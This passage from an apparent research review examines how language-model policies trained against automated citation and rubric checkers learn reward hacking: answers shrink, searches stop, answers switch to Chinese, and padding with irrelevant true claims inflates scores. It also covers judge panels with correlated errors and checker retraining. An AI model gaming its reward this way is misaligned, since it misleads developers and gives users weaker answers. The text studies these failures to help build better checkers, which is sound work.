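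Much of the collapse came from how the researchers connected the checker. The system cut the retrieved evidence to 256 tokens (word fragments), which left one or two sentences of each passage. Raising the limit to 768 tokens increased the support rate from 0 to 35.7 percent. Splitting the answer more carefully into single claims raised it to 37.5 percent, and using GPT-4o-mini to judge the claims raised it to between 65.6 and 77.5 percent. A benchmark that supplies complete evidence and ready-made claims would not reveal these problems. A developer could find them by running the checker on just a few hundred of the policy's own answers and looking at the spread of its verdicts.

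### Short answers, no searches and a switch to Chinese

GPT-4o-mini's verdicts varied enough to train on, but the policy found a series of shortcuts:

1. With GPT-4o-mini as the checker, average answer length fell from 394 to 130 characters. An answer with fewer claims gives the checker fewer chances to find a contradiction. The researchers introduced a penalty of 0.3 for answers under 50 characters and 0.5 for answers without the required tags, and the average recovered to 216 characters.
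2. The policy then stopped searching on 98 percent of questions and answered from memory. The researchers added a bonus of 0.1 for searching. The policy searched on 96.6 percent of questions, but its answers shrank again, to 141 characters.
3. The researchers next limited the number of searches, checks and turns according to the difficulty of the question. The policy now wrote 64.4 percent of its answers in Chinese, although its training data were in English. The checker's instructions were also in English, and the researchers suspect that Chinese answers were less likely to be marked as contradicted.
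4. They added "Always respond in English" to the instructions and trained the model again, which ended the Chinese answers.

The reward formula helps explain the short answers. Credit for length makes up one-sixth of the base and reaches its maximum at 80 characters, so an 80-character answer that has nothing in common with the reference gets a base of 0.167. If its only claim is supported and the checker is fully confident, the reward doubles to 0.33. A longer answer with the same base, three supported claims and one contradicted claim gets φ = (3 − 1.5) / 4 = 0.375 and a reward of 0.23. Ji and colleagues multiplied the base by a factor for support so that good support could not make up for a wrong answer, but the credit for length partly undermines this.

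In one example, a patient asked whether eating psoriasis flakes could cause prion disease. The trained policy answered, "It may not lead to prion disease, but avoid eating psoriasis flakes." The checker accepted the single claim it found. Its verdict may well have been correct, but the answer is of little use to someone who wants to know why. The checker may also be correct when the policy refuses to search, since evidence the policy never retrieves cannot contradict its answer. Only the switch to Chinese seems to exploit checker errors, but the researchers did not measure how accurately GPT-4o-mini judged the Chinese answers.

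The researchers present each shortcut as the result of blocking the one before, but their training curves show the same shortcuts in the run without counter-measures. Answers shortened at about step 60, searches declined at about step 110 and other languages appeared at about step 140. The later shortcuts seem to have been available all along, and the counter-measures may only have changed how quickly the policy reached them.

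### How much the medical results show

From these runs, Ji and colleagues conclude that training with a moderate checker, such as the small classifier, produces a better policy than training with a strict or generous one. The policy trained with the classifier kept its answer length and search habits, but the evidence on answer quality is weaker. Its BERTScore was 0.600, compared with 0.599 for the policy whose checker had collapsed and 0.601 for the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini and all the counter-measures. Ji and colleagues trained each setup only once, and acknowledge that the gap between the classifier and GPT-4o-mini could be noise. Halving the classifier's weight in the reward lowered the BERTScore to 0.531, and doubling it lowered the score to 0.545, both far larger changes than the differences between the checkers.

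They also report a classifier support rate of 54 percent when the policy is Qwen2.5-7B and 85 percent when it is Qwen3-4B, a smaller but newer model. They describe these as results on the same pairs of claims and evidence, but the pairs can't be identical because two policies write different claims. The 54 percent is also uncertain, because another table in the paper lists about 80 percent for the same checker and policy.

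If the difference is real, a developer can't assume that a checker's pass rate will carry over from one policy to another. But the difference doesn't show that the checker became less accurate, because Qwen3-4B may have written either better-supported claims or more unsupported claims that the classifier accepted. Telling these apart would require human verdicts, which the study doesn't have. The paper also says that GPT-4o-mini computed the support rates, so the 86.1 percent for the policy trained against GPT-4o-mini comes from the same checker the policy was trained to satisfy.

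### True claims that don't answer the question

Other work rewards models for making true statements in long answers that don't cite sources. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with VeriScore, a program that splits an answer into claims and uses a language model to check each one against web search results. The basic reward is S / (T + 1), where T is the number of claims and S is the number that the search results support.

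This reward rises when the policy adds true but irrelevant claims. An answer with five supported claims out of ten scores 5/11 = 0.45. Adding 20 true statements on a related subject raises the score to 25/31 = 0.81. In an early experiment, the researchers asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law.

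The researchers tried adding a reward for detail, which grows with the number of supported claims, and a reward for relevance, for which the untrained model judged whether the policy's answer or its own was better. The table shows averages over six sets of questions. The last column is the share of questions for which another judge, GPT-4o, preferred the trained model's answer to the untrained model's.

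| Reward | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 45.0% | 23.5 | |
| Basic reward | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Basic and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Basic and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, with more weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The reward for detail produced the best factual scores and the least popular answers. Chen and colleagues read those answers and found that the policy had included more general statements that were correct but less relevant to the question. The relevance reward reversed the decline in preference without any improvement in the factual checker, as one would expect if the problem was an incomplete reward. It lowered factual precision by less than two points compared with the basic reward alone.

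Training and the final evaluation used different language models to check claims, so the gains in precision are less likely to come from the quirks of one model. However, both used the VeriScore method, and no human raters checked the results. The last column also measures overall quality, so irrelevant claims may not explain all of its changes.

In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) later tried to reproduce the method and found much smaller effects. They used about a tenth of the published number of training steps and adjusted only a small set of added parameters. Factual precision on biographies rose from 35.8 to 36.9 percent, and the number of supported claims fell. The short training may explain the small gain, so this result is weak evidence about the full method.

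They also counted filler claims, which are supported but irrelevant to the question. The average reward rose with the number of filler claims in an answer, but this doesn't show that training made filler more common. The trained model included at least one filler claim in 36 percent of its biographies, the low end of the 36 to 46 percent range among models that gave long answers. On biographies, about 12 percent of the untrained model's supported claims were irrelevant, compared with 11 percent for the trained model. On general questions, the shares were 20 and 25 percent. The trained model in this comparison had the relevance reward, which may have limited the filler.

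Amatya and colleagues also had people check VeriScore's verdicts, which the other studies did not do. Two of the researchers independently judged 300 claims without seeing the verdicts, 50 from each of six models, including the one trained against VeriScore. The sample contained equal numbers of claims that VeriScore had accepted and rejected. Where the two people agreed, about 97 percent of VeriScore's acceptances were correct, but only 65 percent of its rejections were. In this evenly split sample, VeriScore therefore accepted about 4 percent of the claims it should have rejected and rejected roughly a quarter of those it should have accepted.

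An incomplete reward explains these figures better than policies that learned to fool the checker. The figures don't rule out that an individual model learned to fool it, because the researchers did not report error rates for each of the six models, and 50 claims would be too few to measure a small change. The researchers used another language model to decide which claims were irrelevant, and it was less reliable. It correctly judged 99 percent of the claims it kept but only 55 percent of those it marked as irrelevant, so there was probably less filler than the researchers counted.

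These studies also use a looser standard than support by a cited source, because VeriScore accepts a claim if any of ten search results supports it. When the researchers rechecked the biographies against passages from each subject's Wikipedia article, the passages supported only about two-fifths of the claims that web search had supported. Having to cite a source would make filler somewhat harder for a policy to produce, but general facts are often the easiest to source.

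## Stronger checkers and panels of checkers

A better checker should make false passes rarer, though it can't fix an incomplete reward. A developer can look for a stronger checker, or combine the verdicts of several and hope that wording that misleads one won't mislead the others.

### A weak judge and a strong judge

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained the same policy, Qwen2.5-7B, against judges of different quality. The policy answered medical and scientific questions, each with a rubric of weighted criteria, most of them facts that a good answer should state. The judge marked each criterion as met or unmet, and the reward was the weighted share marked as met. The answers had no citations, but the judge's task was similar to a citation checker's because it had to decide whether a text contains what a statement requires.

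The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B. Mahmoud and colleagues compared both with a reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which was not used to compute the reward. On answers from the untrained policy, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83 percent of medical criteria and 76 percent of scientific ones. The strong judge agreed on 92 percent in both subjects.

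The paper also reports false positives, but as shares of all criteria. By the panel's count, the untrained policy met only about 30 percent of the criteria. Dividing by the unmet criteria instead gives a false-pass rate of roughly 15 percent in medicine and 28 percent in science for the weak judge, and 7 to 8 percent for the strong one. Youden's index is then about 0.6 for the weak judge and 0.8 for the strong one. If the errors were random, both policies would keep improving, but the one trained with the weak judge would learn more slowly.

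To see whether that happened, Mahmoud and colleagues tested each policy every 25 training steps on 300 questions it had not trained on. They looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit, meaning those it marked as met now but not at the previous test. The exploitation rate is the share of these that the panel unanimously rejects:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel judges reject / weight of all newly credited criteria.

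If the judge newly credits ten equally weighted criteria and all three panel judges reject four of them, the rate is 40 percent. A criterion that only two panel judges reject doesn't count, so Mahmoud and colleagues treat the rate as a lower bound.

| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitation rate, medicine | rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Exploitation rate, science | rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |
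| HealthBench score (0.214 before training) | peak 0.293, final 0.277 | peak 0.319, final 0.316 |

HealthBench is a separate set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and another model, GPT-4.1, graded the answers. The policy trained against the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost about a fifth of its gain by step 450, but it still finished well above its starting score. The other policy kept almost all of its gain.

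The exploitation rate can rise even if the policy isn't getting better at misleading the judge. Suppose the judge wrongly credits 39 new criteria at every test, while the number it rightly credits falls from 61 to 21 as the policy runs out of real improvements to make. The rate rises from 39 to 65 percent, but the number of new errors stays the same. The total rewards are better evidence. The weak judge's score kept rising to the end of training, while the panel's score in medicine went from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and ended at 0.36. The weak judge must therefore have been passing a growing number of criteria that the panel did not accept. The policy had not reached the limit of its ability, because the same model kept improving with the strong judge.

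Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with the weak judge on policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters. The exploitation rate again started near 39 percent and rose by about 25 points. They trained each setup only once, so the differences between runs are uncertain, but the weak judge produced the same pattern at all three sizes.

### How the judges failed

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training judge credited a criterion that the whole panel rejected. GPT-5.4 described in one sentence why each verdict was wrong, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three groups:

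- In 36 percent of cases, the judge accepted part of a compound criterion. Usually the criterion required two things and the answer contained one.
- In 35 percent, the judge treated something unstated as if the answer had stated it. It inferred the missing statement from context, or accepted a recommendation without the reason that the criterion also required.
- In 29 percent, the judge matched too loosely. Usually the answer was on the right topic but did not make the required point.

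The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same and hardly changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the errors come from a general difficulty with this kind of grading and not from blind spots in one model. Their method may exaggerate the similarity, because they told GPT-5.4 to describe only the logical structure of each failure, not its content. Two judges that were wrong about quite different facts could therefore get the same description.

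Two of these failures also apply to citations. A judge that matches by topic would accept the sentence about the tram's opening and closing dates as support for a claim about how many passengers it carried. A judge that accepts a compound claim when only part of it is supported would pass "It closed in 1962 because passengers preferred the bus" even though the source gives only the date. The second failure may be worse for citations than for rubrics. A rubric fixes what the answer must contain, but a policy that cites sources writes its own claims and can add an unsupported clause to any of them. Splitting claims into single facts would help with compound claims but not with topical matching.

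Treating unstated content as stated carries over less well to citation checking, because a citation judge has to accept some inferences. For example, the attribution standard lets a reader work out George Harrison's age from two dates. The difficulty is telling sound inferences from guesses.

### When the rubric is the problem

Training with the strong judge did not make the policy's answers better overall. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare pairs of medical answers from the policy before and after this training. The panel preferred the trained policy on 86 percent of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy on 78 percent when it did not. The trained policy's answers were nearly three times as long, and they scored higher on completeness but lower on factual correctness, relevance and conciseness.

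About 90 percent of the rubric weight rewarded answers for including something, and less than 9 percent penalized errors or unwanted content. This is the padding problem again, and a more accurate judge still applies the same incomplete rubric. The strong judge did help, since overall quality in medicine fell less than half as much with it as with the weak one.

### A stopping signal without a panel

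Running three expensive judges throughout training costs a lot, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a cheaper sign that the policy had stopped improving. They give the policy a question together with its rubric and sample ten answers. They then calculate how probable the policy finds each of those answers with the rubric in its prompt and without it. The difference, averaged per token, is the self-internalization gap:

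gap = average log-probability without the rubric − average log-probability with the rubric.

The gap is calculated without a judge. It is normally negative because the policy could see the rubric when it wrote the answers, and it moves toward zero as the policy learns to answer the same way without seeing the rubric.

In the four main runs, the gap's correlation with the panel's reward was between 0.91 and 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The weak judge's own score never gave a stopping point. The gap and the panel's reward peaked at the same step on the 14-billion-parameter policy, and the gap peaked 75 steps before the reward on the 32-billion-parameter policy.

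The method depends on the policy being able to write good answers when told what they should contain. Even the untrained medical policy could do this, scoring 0.75 with the panel when it could see the rubric, about twice the best score training achieved without it. Citation support may be different, because a policy told to cite only supporting sources may still fail to find them or may misread them. Its answers would then be a poor standard to measure against. Mahmoud and colleagues tested the method only on rubrics.

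### How good the reference panel is

The exploitation rate takes the panel's verdicts as correct, so Mahmoud and colleagues compared the panel members with medical and scientific experts on about 3,200 human verdicts in each subject. They measured agreement with macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "unmet" verdicts. The panel members scored between 79 and 81, similar to published figures for agreement between human experts.

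The strong training judge scored 80 in both subjects, about as well as the panel members did. Any error that the panel shared with the strong judge would not count as exploitation, so the true rate of bad credits in the strong-judge runs could be higher than 15 to 28 percent.

The weak judge scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science, only four to six points below the strong one. Based on this test, a developer might reasonably have picked the cheaper judge, but training against the two judges gave very different results. The experts rated answers by GPT-4 and GPT-4-turbo, not by the trained policies, so their verdicts measure only static agreement.

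Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which a strong reference failed too. Judges that answered without written reasoning could be exploited at every size. Judges that reasoned first held up better, but the policies trained against them also fooled the "gold" judge meant to measure true quality. If a stronger training judge removes the errors that the reference would catch, the remaining errors are the ones the reference also misses.

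Other results on stronger checkers are mixed. Gupta and Joshi report that in the programming experiments by Plesner and colleagues, a policy reached a best reward of 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge and 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge. In mathematics, a verifier that was far more accurate than a rule-based checker on fixed tests improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points. In the medical study by Ji and colleagues, the stronger checker produced the worse-behaved policy.

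### Combining several checkers

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of turning several scores into one reward. The first takes their mean. The second, worst-case scoring, takes the lowest. The third subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

reward = mean of the scores − λ × variance of the scores,

where λ sets the size of the penalty. The table applies the three rules to five citation judges that answer 1 for support and 0 for none, with λ = 0.5, the value that worked best when Coste and colleagues used the reward models to choose among answers.

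| Judges that accept the citation | Mean | Worst case | Disagreement penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.72 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.48 |
| 1 of 5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.12 |

Under mean scoring, a citation that misleads a single judge still earns some reward, which a policy can learn from. Worst-case scoring removes this incentive as long as at least one judge rejects the citation. If all five judges accept it, all three rules give it full reward.

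Coste and colleagues used the experimental design of Gao and colleagues, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of human raters. They trained five small reward models on the same data with different random seeds, and in some runs swapped the labels on 25 percent of the training comparisons to imitate disagreement among people. When they picked the best of up to 12,500 answers, combining the reward models improved the final gold score by about 30 percent with clean labels and 75 percent with noisy ones. Averaging the models' scores still led to over-optimization when the labels were noisy, but worst-case scoring and the disagreement penalty did not.

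Under reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced over-optimization but didn't remove it. Adding a small penalty for drifting from the starting policy removed the rest with no visible downside. With a single reward model, the drift penalty had to be 20 times larger to do the same, and the policy's final quality was lower.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reached a less favorable conclusion. Their tasks included the one Roit and colleagues studied, in which an entailment classifier rewards news summaries. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models by fine-tuning five separately pretrained models five times each. The reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. The 3-billion-parameter entailment classifiers, for example, averaged 91.3 percent with a standard deviation of half a percentage point. But when one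 reward model picked the best of several answers, models from other pretraining runs rated its choices much lower than it did. In the experiment that tracked agreement during reinforcement learning, the reward models disagreed more about the policy's outputs as training continued.

This disagreement makes it useful to combine models. Combinations did better than single models, and those whose members came from different pretraining runs did best. But policies still exploited errors that every member shared. Policies trained for factual consistency wrote summaries that were too short, and policies trained on preferences between summaries wrote ones that were too long. Eisenstein and colleagues also found that worst-case scoring did worse than the other rules, though it had worked well for Coste and colleagues. Coste and colleagues got their labels from a model, while Eisenstein and colleagues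 used human ratings for two of their three tasks.

### Nine judges and about two votes

The models in these early ensembles were closely related. A panel of language models from different companies might make more varied errors, and *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured whether it does. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The test used 1,000 items, each labeled by 100 people, and the majority label counted as correct.

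Kohli calculated how strongly the judges' errors coincide. The correlation φ is 0 if two judges err independently and 1 if they err on exactly the same items, and its average over all pairs of judges was 0.391. A formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of effective votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ),

where k is the number of judges. For nine judges, this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18. The formula also shows how little extra judges add. Three judges give 1.68 effective votes, five give 1.95, and no number of judges could give more than 1 / 0.391 = 2.6.

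The panel of nine judges was right on 72.0 percent of the items, barely more than its best member, at 71.8 percent. Kohli estimated that independent judges with the same individual accuracies would have reached about 94 percent. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, but the rate would have been about 0.02 percent if their errors were independent. On two similar datasets, the best single judge beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points. More sophisticated weighting of the votes closed at most 11 percent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges.

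These items overstate the problem somewhat because they are unusually ambiguous. At least 80 percent of the people agreed on the label for only 179 of the 1,000 items. On those, the panel had 2.67 effective votes, which is better but far from nine.

An invented example shows how shared errors affect a citation reward. It uses nine copies of the checker from the agreement table, each with a false-pass rate of 20 percent and a false-fail rate of 6.7 percent. A simple way to give their errors a correlation of 0.391 is to assume that all nine share one verdict on 39.1 percent of citations and judge independently on the rest.

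| Rule | False-pass rate | False-fail rate | Youden's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 20% | 6.7% | 0.73 |
| Majority of nine, independent errors | 2.0% | about 0% | 0.98 |
| Majority of nine, shared errors | 9.0% | 2.6% | 0.88 |
| All nine must accept, shared errors | 7.8% | 31% | 0.61 |

Voting cuts the false-pass rate by more than half, but it would have cut the rate to a tenth if the judges had been independent. The judges' shared verdicts alone let through 0.391 × 20 = 7.8 percent of bad citations, and neither adding judges nor using a stricter voting rule can reduce that 7.8 percent.

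These rates are static, and training can change them. Training discourages bad citations that only a few judges accept, because they get little reward from the panel, but those that all nine accept get the full reward. If the policy learns to produce them, the panel's false-pass rate rises just as a single judge's would. The panel's advantage is that such citations are rarer to begin with, so the policy is less likely to find them.

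### Do newer or more varied judges help?

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested three newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, as judges on pairs of answers where one is known to be better. Each was 91 to 93 percent accurate, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so their three votes carried about as much information as 1.4 independent votes. Judges from different companies shared about as many errors as judges from the same company. The errors of five small open models were less correlated, at 0.20, but those models were only about 66 percent accurate.

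Mixing the two groups gave the highest number of effective votes but not always the most accurate majority. A mixed panel of eleven judges had 3.8 effective votes and a majority accuracy of 91.5 percent, while the three newest judges alone reached 93.3 percent. On a second dataset, where the newest judges were less accurate, the mixed panel did better, at 71 percent to 68. An independent but poor judge adds both information and mistakes, and which matters more depends on how good the other judges are.

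*SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labeling for online shopping, used 21 combinations of models and prompts as judges. The panel outperformed every individual judge, even though it had only 2.6 effective votes by Kohli's formula. Errors correlated at 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt.

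Hossain and colleagues also tried to correct for shared errors by giving less credit to agreement among judges that tend to fail together. Their tests closest to citation checking used eight sets of human-labeled claims checked against documents. Neither of their two methods did better than a plain majority vote on these sets, but each test had only about 150 examples.

Developers may not be able to detect a failing panel by tracking the correlation between its judges' votes either. In a controlled test, Hossain and colleagues changed the reference labels so that judges with a bias toward one answer position were wrong together on a fifth of the pairs. The panel's verdicts got worse, but the measured correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07, and the number of effective votes appeared to rise from 3.4 to 6.0. A model that learned to mislead one group of judges might cause the same false improvement.

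### What unanimity and extra judges cost

If a panel accepts a citation only when every judge does, one judge's mistake is enough to reject a good citation. In the invented example, this rule rejects 31 percent of good citations, compared with 2.6 percent for a majority vote. Under the same rule, a panel that included GPT-OSS-120B would reject at least the 47 percent of good citations that this model rejected in the benchmark by Leung and colleagues.

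A checker that fails this many good citations is also easier to exploit. Under the majority rule in the example, good citations pass 97 percent of the time, so a misleading wording that passes 75 percent of the time gradually disappears. Under the unanimous rule, good citations pass only 69 percent of the time, so the same wording would spread if it could mislead all nine judges at once 75 percent of the time.

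Each added judge also increases the number of verdicts needed. Nine judges would have to return more than 100 million verdicts on support for the estimated 12 million citations in DR Tulu's training. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) also notes that ensembles of reward models take extra memory and computation. By Kohli's formula, three judges provide about three-quarters of the effective votes that nine would. A developer could also save calls by sending only accepted citations to a second judge, but the saving shrinks during training because nearly all of a trained policy's citations pass the first judge.

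We don't yet know whether a panel is worth this cost as a reward for citations. According to Gupta and Joshi, nobody has tested the methods for combining correlated language-model judges inside reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning results of Coste and colleagues and Eisenstein and colleagues come from small reward models that differ mainly in their random seeds. Language-model panels have been tested almost entirely on fixed sets of items, rather than on outputs from a model trained to satisfy the panel.

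## Retraining the checker on the policy's own outputs

A panel of judges stays fixed while the policy changes, so the policy can still learn to exploit errors that all the judges share. Another remedy is to retrain the checker during the run on citations the current policy wrote. The argument is that a checker is accurate on text that resembles its training examples, and the policy's outputs resemble them less as training continues. If so, a good benchmark score reflects the checker's accuracy for only a limited number of training steps, after which the developer has to restore that accuracy.

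### The loop and its labels

A refresh of this kind repeats five steps:

1. Train the policy against a frozen checker for a set number of steps.
2. Sample answers from the current policy and pair each claim with the sources it cites.
3. Label each pair as supporting or unsupporting.
4. Retrain the checker on the new labels, with or without older ones.
5. Freeze the new checker and resume training the policy.

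A developer who can't change a judge's parameters can only rewrite its instructions or add examples to them.

The result depends heavily on where the labels in step 3 come from. The invented checker from the earlier example is only 44 percent accurate once a misleading kind of citation makes up 60 percent of the total. If it labels its own retraining data, 56 percent of the labels are wrong, and nearly all of these errors are misleading citations labeled sound. A stronger judge that accepted only 30 percent of the misleading kind and was right on 95 percent of the rest would still mislabel 20 percent of the data, and the retrained checker would learn those mistakes. Human raters' judgments are the standard for accuracy, so their labels are the best available, but human raters are slow.

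### Exact labels at every step

In mathematics and programming, a program can supply the labels. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, used this to retrain a checker at every training step. Their policy, a 7-billion-parameter model, solved competition problems, and a program compared its answers with a key or ran its code against tests. Because that verdict covers only the final result, they added a process reward model, a second language model that scores a solution as the policy writes it. Its score for a whole solution is

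score = β × log(P_checker / P_reference),

where P_checker is the probability that the process reward model gives the solution, P_reference is the probability under a fixed copy of the starting model, and β is a constant. Training raises the score of right solutions and lowers the score of wrong ones. Applying the same formula to a single token gives a reward for that token, so the researchers never had to label individual steps.

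To test whether retraining mattered, Cui and colleagues trained a process reward model on 500,000 solutions written by other models, then froze it in one run and kept updating it in another. They measured its accuracy by pairing right and wrong solutions from the policy and counting how often the right one scored higher. The frozen model started with high accuracy and gradually lost it, while the updated one became more accurate and trained a better policy. A third process reward model, which had no advance training, at first scored every solution zero, yet it did much better than the one trained on 500,000 solutions. Cui and colleagues suspect that starting the checker and the policy from the same model helped, since this checker learned only from the policy's own solutions.

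Some of the frozen model's decline could have come from harder material, since Zhou and colleagues found that better policies make subtler mistakes. But the updated model improved while its policy did, so it could still learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones. This is good evidence that frozen checkers lose accuracy as the policy changes and that retraining on fresh, correct labels prevents it. The labels took almost no resources to produce here, and retraining took 151 of the 680 seconds in each step. The policy's reward also included the program's exact verdict, which limited how far the policy could exploit errors in the process reward model. A citation checker has neither a nearly free source of correct labels nor an exact verdict to add to the reward.

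Refreshing the checker less often still requires enough data each time. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) describes three rounds of training for an agent that acts over many steps. In the first round, the checker learned from the starting policy's runs, and the policy then trained against it for 400 steps, until its success rate leveled off. A checker trained on 10,000 runs was too easy to exploit, which the researchers attributed to too little data. They also trained several checkers on different parts of the data, but comparing them gave no warning of the exploitation because all their scores kept rising during training. If a citation checker needed 10,000 labeled citations per refresh, five raters working at the pace Rashkin and colleagues measured would need about 1,000 hours in total.

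### Labels from the checker itself

Chen and Pan (2026), in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, tested what happens when a model's training labels come from the model itself. Their model can both create images and answer questions about them, so it can judge whether its own images match the prompt. In one set of runs, they froze a copy of the judging part and trained the model against it. The judge's score rose in all five runs, while the average score from three separately developed image-rating models fell. The model's score on GenEval, an outside benchmark, fell by 7.6 points. The images still looked plausible but departed from their prompts. In one case a white truck became a van, much like a nearly correct citation that gets one detail wrong.

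Chen and Pan measured staleness with Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores rank the images in the same order and 0 when the rankings are unrelated. The correlation between the frozen judge's scores and those of the three rating models fell from 0.76 to 0.18 as the policy moved away from its starting point.

They then retrained the judge after every 2,000 training steps on the policy's current images, labeled by the judge itself, and froze it again. Agreement recovered after each retraining and then decayed before the next one. Over five rounds, peak agreement fell steadily from 0.50 to 0.19.

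This study used three learned models as its reference instead of human raters, and those models rated visual appeal as well as fidelity to the prompt. A correlation can also fall just because a trained policy's outputs vary less. The loss on GenEval suggests that the judge did fail, but the size of the drop in human agreement is unknown.

Most citation training also differs from this setup because the judge is a separate model. GPT-4.1-mini's parameters stayed the same while DR Tulu trained, whereas a judge that shares parameters with the policy can change as a side effect of training. When Chen and Pan allowed this, the judge's accuracy on a fixed set of good and bad images fell from 0.812 to 0.630 (0.5 is chance), and the GenEval loss grew to 9.4 points. A developer who lets a policy grade its own citations would face the same risk.

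The weakness of self-made labels carries over more directly, since a checker can't learn to detect an error from labels that contain it. Work on text also supports this. Gupta and Joshi describe a reward based on a model's certainty about its own answers. The policy exploited a frozen version of this reward near step 100. An updated version held up for 150 steps, but longer runs in other studies collapsed. In another experiment, which used the majority answer among the policy's own attempts as the label, the reward's accuracy fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps, while the reward itself kept rising.

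Chen and Pan's fix adds a small amount of outside judgment. They let the judge change with the policy for the first 250 steps, then froze it and used the three rating models to score one image in sixteen (three of the twelve images in a group, in about a quarter of the training steps). A program chose the steps and images where the model's current judgment had moved furthest from the frozen copy's. This method beat training with an outside judge that scored every image, on two benchmarks and for two image generators. The result favors using a small number of independent scores, but Chen and Pan used them as rewards and corrections, not to retrain the judge.

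### Fresh labels from people

Researchers were updating reward models with new human labels well before citation rewards became common. In *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI alternated between collecting large batches of human comparisons and retraining their models on all the comparisons collected so far. In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic updated their preference models and policies about once a week with fresh human feedback.

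GopherCite is the closest application of this method to citations. It used several rounds of ratings, and its reward model remained useful after the policy had trained against it. The result doesn't show how much the later rounds contributed, because there was no comparison policy trained only on first-round ratings.

Human comparisons usually record which answer is better overall, and an answer can lose for many reasons, such as a bad citation or missing information. These labels suit a reward model for overall quality but can mislead a developer who uses them to test or retrain a citation checker.

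### How a perfect checker can look useless

Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, show that a checker's score on the policy's newest outputs can drop because the policy has improved. They show that the natural rule of retraining the checker whenever this score drops can therefore damage a good checker.

The problem arises when success has several parts but the developer labels only overall success. Suppose an answer succeeds if its citations are sound and it answers the question well. The developer tests the citation checker by its AUC (area under the curve), the chance that it scores a randomly chosen successful answer above a randomly chosen failed one, counting ties as half. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

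Some failed answers have unsound citations. The others have sound citations and fail for another reason, and q is their share of all failed answers. The AUC is then a weighted average:

AUC = (1 − q) × A_own + q × A_cross

A_own is the chance that the checker scores a successful answer above a failed one with unsound citations, which is what the developer wants to measure. A_cross is the same chance when the failed answer has sound citations. Sound citations give the checker no basis for scoring an answer lower, so A_cross doesn't measure how well it checks citations.

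A perfect citation checker gives 1 to every answer with sound citations and 0 to the rest. It ranks successful answers above those with unsound citations, so A_own is 1. It gives successful answers the same score as failed ones with sound citations, so A_cross is 0.5. The AUC is therefore 1 − q/2.

In the invented example below, training fixes the citations faster than it fixes the rest of the answer. The flawed checker has an A_own of 0.9 and an A_cross of 0.6, because it also gives higher scores to answers that sound complete.

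| Out of 1,000 answers | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Successful | 300 | 600 |
| Failed, unsound citations | 420 | 20 |
| Failed, sound citations | 280 | 380 |
| q | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| AUC of the perfect checker | 0.80 | 0.525 |
| AUC of the flawed checker | 0.78 | 0.615 |

The perfect checker has not changed, but late in training its AUC is close to chance and the flawed checker scores higher. The flawed checker overtakes it when q exceeds L / (L + G), where L is how far the flawed checker trails the perfect one on A_own and G is how far it leads on A_cross. Here the threshold is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.5. A developer who used this score to choose between checkers would come to favor the flawed one, which judges something other than citations.

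Late in training, the AUC also no longer indicates the checker's real skill. Early on, an AUC of 0.80 with q = 0.40 implies that A_own is at least 0.67, but later an AUC of 0.525 with q = 0.95 is compatible with any A_own from 0 to 1.

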